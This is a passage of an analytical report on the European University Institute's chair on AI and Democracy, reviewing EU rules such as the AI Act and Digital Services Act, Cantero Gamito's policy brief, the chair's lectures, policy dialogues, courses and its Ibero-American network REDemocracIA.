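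The AI Act is more detailed than the report on labels. It requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that other software can detect it. People who publish deepfakes professionally must disclose them. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The 2024 text also set August 2026 as the date for these duties, and the Commission proposed giving companies with systems already on sale until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks.

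The Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, comes closest to Innerarity's account of platforms. It requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their design, including their recommendation systems, could harm civic debate and elections. They must repeat the assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and must undergo yearly independent audits. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

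But enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under the Act. The delay supports Innerarity's view that penalties come too late, though it also suggests that a good rule achieves little without an authority willing and able to apply it.

### Cantero Gamito's case for industrial power

Marta Cantero Gamito made enforcement central to her policy brief *AI governance and the EU's strategic role in 2025*, which the School published in August 2025. She argues that regulatory ambition no longer gives Europe enough influence, and that Europe must combine its rules with industrial capacity. Ferreyros Soto (2025) reprinted the English text in full in *La gobernanza de la IA y el papel estratégico de la UE*.

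The brief was probably not an official publication of the chair. Cantero Gamito belonged to the chair's team, but she signed the brief as a research fellow of the School. The funding note mentions the EU's education and culture agency, but neither the chair nor the Spanish ministry that funded the chair. The School named the chair when it was involved in other work, as in the abstract of another brief, *Is artificial intelligence threatening democracy?*, which credits the chair with the meeting that the brief summarises.

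Cantero Gamito compares governments to a flock of birds. When uncertain, they follow whoever moves first, often without weighing the alternatives. Poorer countries may adopt a powerful country's rules because they depend on its technology or lack the staff to write their own. Governments then sign the same statements and use the same language without agreeing on much. She thinks the flock's predators may be companies that control computing power, the most capable models or technical standards. These companies can use that control to change a government's course without persuading it.

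Companies and governments elsewhere often followed Europe's rules, but Cantero Gamito thinks this influence is fading. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Europe depends on computing infrastructure that others own and has few companies large enough to spread its standards abroad. The European Commission has also shelved a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

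In *The Governance Trilemma*, Cantero Gamito (2024) examines the relationship between state, society and market, and describes the EU's problem as an "impossibility trilemma". She argues that no policy can prioritise state sovereignty, individual autonomy and unrestricted innovation all at once. A state that protects its sovereignty and its citizens' autonomy will restrict innovation. One that promotes innovation and autonomy loses control, and one that seeks control and technological leadership leaves little room for privacy or dissent.

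The claim that the three goals are incompatible depends largely on the word "unrestricted". In a true trilemma, any two of the goals are compatible. But a privacy law already restricts innovation, so autonomy and unrestricted innovation conflict even without sovereignty. If innovation can be restricted, the three goals still conflict, but a government can have some of each. Cantero Gamito's recommendations seem to assume this milder version. They include strong enforcement of rights, European control of infrastructure and public investment in AI, which together serve all three goals.

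The recommendations are more specific than the UNESCO report's, partly because they address one political system with its own budget and laws. She wants better-funded national authorities, support for public-interest lawsuits, and binding conditions on openness and democratic oversight for companies that receive EU money. She also proposes a publicly funded but independent network of experts to evaluate powerful models, and a permanent council to advise the EU on technology and geopolitics.

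Cantero Gamito disagrees most sharply with the 2024 report about global standards. Innerarity urges states to keep pursuing universal standards despite their rivalry. She thinks universal agreement is now unlikely and prefers coalitions of willing states that recognise one another's AI rules if those rules meet shared standards. This is more realistic, but as she acknowledges, countries without the resources to join such arrangements would have to live with rules that others wrote.

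They also differ over the role of companies. Innerarity wants assessments to involve citizens, governments, civil society and private firms. Cantero Gamito warns that this format can blur responsibility and let companies capture the process, because the firms that advise on the rules also profit from them. Her argument is stronger, and it fits Innerarity's own account of platforms that claim to be neutral while controlling access.

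Industrial strength alone will not make AI democratic. A European company could build a fraud-scoring system on European servers and treat applicants as badly as a foreign one would. Public funding helps only if its conditions are enforceable, and Cantero Gamito does not define the democratic oversight she wants to require. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, also argues that Europe must combine regulation with industrial policy, but warns that a turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight.

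Innerarity was cautious about technological sovereignty. In *Unpacking AI sovereignty*, Bosoer and Innerarity (2025) advise governments to say what they want to control and to concentrate on areas where they have an advantage. They also warn against "sovereignty washing", which they connect with companies that use the language of sovereign AI for their own purposes. For example, a ministry that bought a system labelled "sovereign" from a foreign supplier might have little control over it.

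### Whether anyone used the advice

The clearest evidence of official interest is that UNESCO commissioned the 2024 report, published it and had a senior official introduce it, though it carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions do not commit the organisation. The EUI's repository offers Innerarity's text in English and Spanish, and an online library for global citizenship education also carries the Spanish edition, but this availability does not show that a ministry has acted on it. The 2022 brief, which Innerarity co-wrote, has at least one documented use, but that is a citation in his own UNESCO report.

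It is unclear whether a government, a parliament or a UNESCO body has relied on any of the three texts. Similar conclusions in later official documents would not settle the question. Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, told the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that efforts to bring AI under democratic rules were not keeping up with the technology. Innerarity had said much the same two years earlier, but he had also cited a 2019 Assembly motion in support of independent oversight, so the Assembly may have influenced him instead.

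## Lectures, policy dialogues, teaching and the Ibero-American network

The chair's team wrote for officials and the public, and also met them in person and online. It organised yearly lectures and policy dialogues, taught courses and built a network with Latin America. Innerarity also travelled to give talks, including a keynote in November 2022 at a congress on AI and democracy in the parliament of Aragón, a Spanish region. Two weeks later he took part in the Green Digital Conference, which the chair co-organised, according to the European University Institute's *Activities & Events*.

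### The annual lectures

Helga Nowotny, the chair's senior fellow, gave the first annual lecture, "Will Democracy Survive Artificial Intelligence", on 17 January 2023, and the chair put a recording online. The next evening she and Innerarity presented their books together at a Florence bookshop. Hers was the Italian edition of a book about predictive algorithms and, in the words of its subtitle, "the illusion of control".

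Innerarity objects to prediction because forecasts assume the future will repeat the past. Nowotny argues in her book that people may also adapt their behaviour to a forecast and so help it come true. Suppose software in the invented city predicts few bus passengers in the tenth district, and the company cuts the service. Residents buy cars, passenger numbers fall, and the next year's data confirm the forecast. A council that checked only the software's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

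The title of her lecture also raises a question that Innerarity's 2023 paper left open, because governments might hand political decisions to AI even if it makes them badly.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Yale, spoke on 16 January 2024. The European University Institute's *AI and Democracy Annual Lecture with Professor Luciano Floridi* announced a talk on AI as "a new form of agency" and on whether it helps or obstructs democracy. In his published work, Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act successfully without understanding anything. For example, a fraud-scoring system can stop a family's benefits without understanding what a family is.

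Innerarity could accept much of this, since he also thinks machines lack understanding, and his chair aims to rethink the concepts of action and responsibility. But Floridi's view weakens one of Innerarity's inferences. If a system can succeed at some tasks without understanding them, its lack of common sense does not prove that it will fail at politics. Innerarity needs another reason why politics is different, and his best one is that politics includes deciding what its goals should be.

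John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gave the third lecture, "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy: From Threat to Promise?", on 28 January 2025. The European University Institute's *Chair on AI & Democracy's Annual Lecture 2025 with Professor John Tasioulas* presented the claims that democracy's troubles have causes beyond the risks of AI and that responsibly developed AI could help renew democratic systems at a time of very low public trust.

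The first claim is a useful corrective to Innerarity's UNESCO report, which blames the digital environment for much of the harm to public debate. If people distrust a government because it is corrupt or their wages have stagnated, a better recommendation algorithm will do little to restore their trust. The second claim fits Innerarity's view that AI can help governments understand what people want. But it depends on the word "responsibly", and somebody has to decide what responsible use is. Innerarity's argument that the people must authorise the goals of algorithmic government applies here too.

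The chair chose three distinguished speakers, but all of them study AI through philosophy or the social sciences. A researcher who builds AI systems would have been better placed to challenge Innerarity's claims about what machines cannot do, which are the part of his theory that has aged worst.

### The policy dialogues

The chair held a policy dialogue every year from 2022 to 2025. Each lasted two days and brought invited academics, officials and people from civil society to Florence. In the letter of invitation to the 2024 meeting, the European University Institute's *High-Level Policy Dialogue on "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy"* (2024), Innerarity asked a speaker to prepare a presentation of about ten minutes.

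The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not disclose who said it or who else was there. The invitation described this as "ensuring confidentiality", which is slightly too strong, because the information itself is not confidential.

The rule lets people speak candidly. An official could admit that her ministry had bought a fraud-scoring system that nobody there knew how to check, and a researcher could later use the story without exposing her. But outsiders cannot take into account who made a claim when they judge it. If they read that participants favoured voluntary audits, they cannot tell whether the idea came from a regulator or from a company that sells audits. Cantero Gamito later warned about this kind of influence in her policy brief.

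The organisers planned a policy brief after each of these three meetings. A brief matters more than usual when the discussion is private, because it may be the only public account of what the group concluded. Ioannis Galariotis, a colleague at the School, wrote the one on the May 2023 dialogue. It appeared the following February as *Is artificial intelligence threatening democracy?*

Galariotis writes that machines can learn from data and propose solutions, but cannot grasp "the subjective reality of democratic politics". He thinks even comprehensive data would not solve this, because it is hard to model how differently people see their society. An AI system might therefore find the solution that best fits a false picture of society. He calls leaving politics to such systems "a significant gamble", but reports that most participants thought AI could become a useful tool for democracies.

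That agreement is weak evidence. The abstract gives neither a count nor the minority's reasons, and its argument about machines closely resembles Innerarity's own. Innerarity's chair had also asked the group to discuss whether AI and democracy were connected, whether AI was a challenge to democracy, and how to transform AI into a tool that helps create democratic structures. The last question encouraged a hopeful answer because it presupposed that such a transformation was possible.

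A year later Innerarity's chair set almost the same three questions for the May 2024 dialogue. The group could have started from the previous year's conclusions and asked, for instance, which uses of AI had helped democracy and where. A better question in the announcement was how far AI could replace traditional political approaches, and in which areas. The answer to that could differ between a tax office and a parliament.

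One contribution in 2024 came from Ted Lechterman, who holds a chair at IE University in Spain. He presented research on the different meanings of calls to "democratise AI" and the puzzles they create, according to IE University's *Policy Dialogue on AI & Democracy* (2024). The chair's team needed this discussion because it had proposed democratising AI two years earlier in a brief whose abstract did not define the phrase.

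Democratising AI could mean letting everyone download a powerful model. But if a parliament later votes to restrict that model, it cannot recall the copies. Wider access would then have reduced the public's control, though both access and control can reasonably be called democratic. A government that promises to democratise AI therefore has to say which it would give up when the two conflict.

The 2025 dialogue, on 19 and 20 May, moved further from Innerarity's original question. The European University Institute listed three themes: inclusion and equity, civic engagement and political participation, and "citizen-centered AI". The organisers were concerned with AI in education, health care and employment, and wanted it designed and governed in ways that reduce disparities.

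This was a sensible change, because Innerarity's claim that AI cannot replace politics has little bearing on inequality. AI can make people less equal without replacing any politician, as in his own example of the Dutch benefits system.

### An open discussion about a "war against democracy"

Three days after the 2025 dialogue, the chair and the School's Policy Leader Fellowship Programme held a more open roundtable, *AI and the War Against Democracy*. They invited policy leaders, visiting fellows and the wider EUI community, and Cantero Gamito moderated. The title was much more alarming than Innerarity's 2023 paper, in which he had called fears of an AI takeover exaggerated. But he was writing about machines that might govern better than humans, while the organisers were worried about people with power. They wrote that governments and companies around the world were using AI in ways that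 increase surveillance, distort public debate and move authority away from democratic institutions.

The organisers planned to discuss threats to public trust, the regulation and economics of AI, and the role of universities. On regulation and economics, they asked whether transparency and audits could "meaningfully counteract" the threats or whether democracies needed more structural change. This question directly challenged Innerarity's UNESCO report, which relies heavily on both remedies. For example, an audit can show that a platform's algorithm favours insulting posts, but it does not give users an alternative platform.

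They also asked whether universities were doing enough to connect technical expertise with democratic values. The chair's choice of annual lecturers raises the same question about its own work. The roundtable's stated aim was to bring out tensions and provoke new thinking, not to provide definitive answers. That suits a discussion among colleagues, but Spain had funded work that public authorities could use, and the chair was in the last months of its four-year grant.

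### What the courses asked people to do

The chair's team taught a seminar in the School's master's programme. The European University Institute lists Innerarity and Andrea Renda, another part-time professor, as coordinators of the group responsible for it. Floridi's lecture was also the annual keynote for the "AI and Democracy" seminar.

The chair offered a wider audience a three-day training course on algorithmic fairness. According to *AI&DEM*, the chair's home page at the European University Institute, the course covered the effects of biased algorithms and ways to use AI fairly and inclusively. It focused on policymaking, decision-making and the workplace, where software can amplify existing discrimination.

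Fairness is harder to teach than this suggests, because it has several reasonable definitions that can conflict. In an invented example, a benefits office uses one fraud-scoring system in two towns with 1,000 applicants each, and fraud is twice as common in the first.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Honest applicants | 900 | 950 |
| Fraudulent applicants flagged | 80 | 40 |
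| Honest applicants flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Share of honest applicants flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged applicants who are honest | 53% | 70% |

The system is fair by one standard, because it catches 80 per cent of the fraud in each town and gives honest applicants in both the same 10 per cent risk of suspicion. But a flagged applicant in the second town is much more likely to be innocent, which makes the system unfair by another standard. The office could raise the cut-off score there to flag fewer honest people. It would then probably miss more fraud in that town, and honest applicants in the first town would face a higher risk of suspicion than those in the second.

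Better software would make fewer mistakes, but it cannot meet both standards at once as long as fraud rates differ and the system still flags some honest people. An engineer can calculate the consequences of each choice, but deciding which kind of unfairness to accept is political. An official could learn this in an afternoon, and it is probably the clearest practical case for Innerarity's claim that somebody has to set the goal.

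Innerarity and Cantero Gamito directed the two-day summer course for the general public in July 2025, held at the Miramar Palace in San Sebastián and online. The standard fee was €87, or €25 for young people who registered early. Participants needed no technical knowledge. According to UIK's *Desafíos democráticos de la Inteligencia Artificial*, the course would begin with how algorithms affect political decisions, public debate and citizens' rights, and would use case studies to teach methods for assessing AI's impact.

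The organisers also planned two practical exercises. In a simulation, participants would make decisions using AI-generated data and face the ethical and political dilemmas involved. In a workshop, groups would imagine a democratic AI and write principles for its design and regulation.

The simulation fits Innerarity's theory well, because participants have to decide for themselves what the data leaves open. The workshop fits it less well, because it focused on principles like those in codes of ethics, which Innerarity considers too weak. The groups might have learned more by designing a procedure, such as one that residents of the tenth district could use to force the council to reconsider its goal. Innerarity's policy advice lacks such a procedure, and a workshop with citizens would have been a good place to start designing one.

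### REDemocracIA

The chair launched REDemocracIA, its Ibero-American network, at an online meeting on 4 October 2022. The network covers Spain, Portugal and Latin America, and was meant to bring together governments, regulators, judges, academics, companies and civil society to compare their policies on AI. The European University Institute's list of speakers included Carme Artigas, the secretary of state whose department funded the chair, and Alexander Stubb, then director of the School and now president of Finland. Elaine Ford of Democracia Digital and Luis Babino of the CIGOB foundation also spoke. At the meeting, the organisers invited other institutions and individuals to join.

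*REDemocracIA*, the European University Institute's concept note on the network, argues that European and Latin American countries have enough in common to learn from each other but must begin by recognising their differences. It describes bimonthly online discussions on subjects including regulatory sandboxes, bias, AI in the courts and neurorights.

The session on regulatory sandboxes took place on 5 December 2022, and Innerarity later recommended them in his UNESCO report. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled trial in which a regulator supervises a new system and relaxes some of the usual rules. A benefits office might, for example, agree with a regulator to test a fraud-scoring system on 500 families for six months. Officials would decide every case without seeing the scores, so no family could lose money because of the software. The regulator would then compare the scores with the officials'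 decisions and the findings of later investigations, and decide whether to allow the system, change it or reject it.

Such a trial could produce some of the evidence that the chair's theory lacks. It would show how often the software wrongly flags honest families, and whether officials can explain its scores. But companies may gain influence over the rules if they run most of the trials. The speakers included Ángela Paloma Martín of SEDIA and Félix García Lausín of the Ibero-American General Secretariat, which supports cooperation between the region's governments. They were well placed to pass ideas on to governments.

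Neurorights are proposed legal protections for brain data and mental privacy, prompted by devices that can measure or influence brain activity. Some of these devices treat illnesses, and others let people control machines. The European University Institute described Chile as the first country to include neurorights in its constitution and noted that a legal committee of the inter-American system had approved a declaration of principles on the subject. The speakers were Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University researcher associated with the Neurorights Foundation; Paula Siverino of UNESCO's bioethics committee; and Moisés Sánchez of the Kamanau foundation in Chile. They were to discuss whether new charters of digital rights should also include neurorights.

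This is an extreme case of the "democracy of recommendations" that Innerarity rejects, though it may seem remote from a fraud score. If a government should not infer what people want from their shopping, it should not infer it from their brain activity either. Chile's example is also a good argument for the network, because a Latin American country acted first on this subject and Europeans could learn from it.

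Later sessions were about more familiar conflicts. One, on intellectual property, took place soon after The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The European University Institute invited Andrés Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, the lawyer Nerea Sanjuan Rodríguez and the digital rights activist Javier Pallero to discuss fair payment for creators. Speakers at a session on work came from AI research and bioethics and included Milagros Miceli of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Before the tenth meeting, on education, the European University Institute warned that Latin American schools were adopting AI unevenly and that vulnerable communities had limited access to it.

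These subjects are important, but their link to democracy became looser as the list grew. A songwriter's claim to payment is mainly about property and income, though it becomes a question about democracy if, for instance, a few AI companies can ignore a copyright law that a parliament has passed. The network also seems to have worked mostly in Spanish. The launch offered Spanish and English, but the sessions on intellectual property and work were in Spanish only. This is a drawback because the network includes Portugal and aims to cover Latin America, where the largest country is Portuguese-speaking Brazil.

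### The handbook for Ibero-America

The network's main publication is *REDemocracIA*, a handbook edited by Cantero Gamito and Bosoer (March 2025). Its chapters grew out of discussions with experts in technology, law and public policy, and with people from companies and civil society. Each chapter offers a way to analyse one problem of AI governance and recommends policies.

The handbook starts from the premise that AI is a political issue as well as a technical one, because the way people design, use and regulate it can strengthen or weaken democratic institutions. The editors identify three difficulties for Latin America: a few technology corporations hold much of the power, local resources for developing AI are limited, and foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act influence the region. They conclude that Latin American countries need rules that suit their own circumstances and draw on experience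 elsewhere without copying it.

A European institute, using European money, described European law as one of the region's difficulties. A country can translate the AI Act in a few weeks, but it may need years to train inspectors to check whether a company's assessment of its own system is honest. Until then, the copied law would do little to protect people in practice. A government with ten qualified inspectors might do better to start by properly checking a short list of systems, such as those that decide on welfare benefits.

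The three difficulties also make one another worse. A government with few AI specialists has to buy systems from large foreign companies and then depends on those companies to explain how the systems work. National rules alone cannot change this, and Cantero Gamito and Bosoer call for coordinated work by governments, universities, companies and civil society. Coordination is a reasonable aim for small countries, which could share inspectors or negotiate with a supplier together. But it conflicts somewhat with the demand for rules that fit each country, since inspectors are easier to share when countries have similar rules.

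The handbook first came out in Spanish, and in March 2025 the European University Institute promised an English translation soon. The institute's repository has since marked the Spanish original as replaced by another item.
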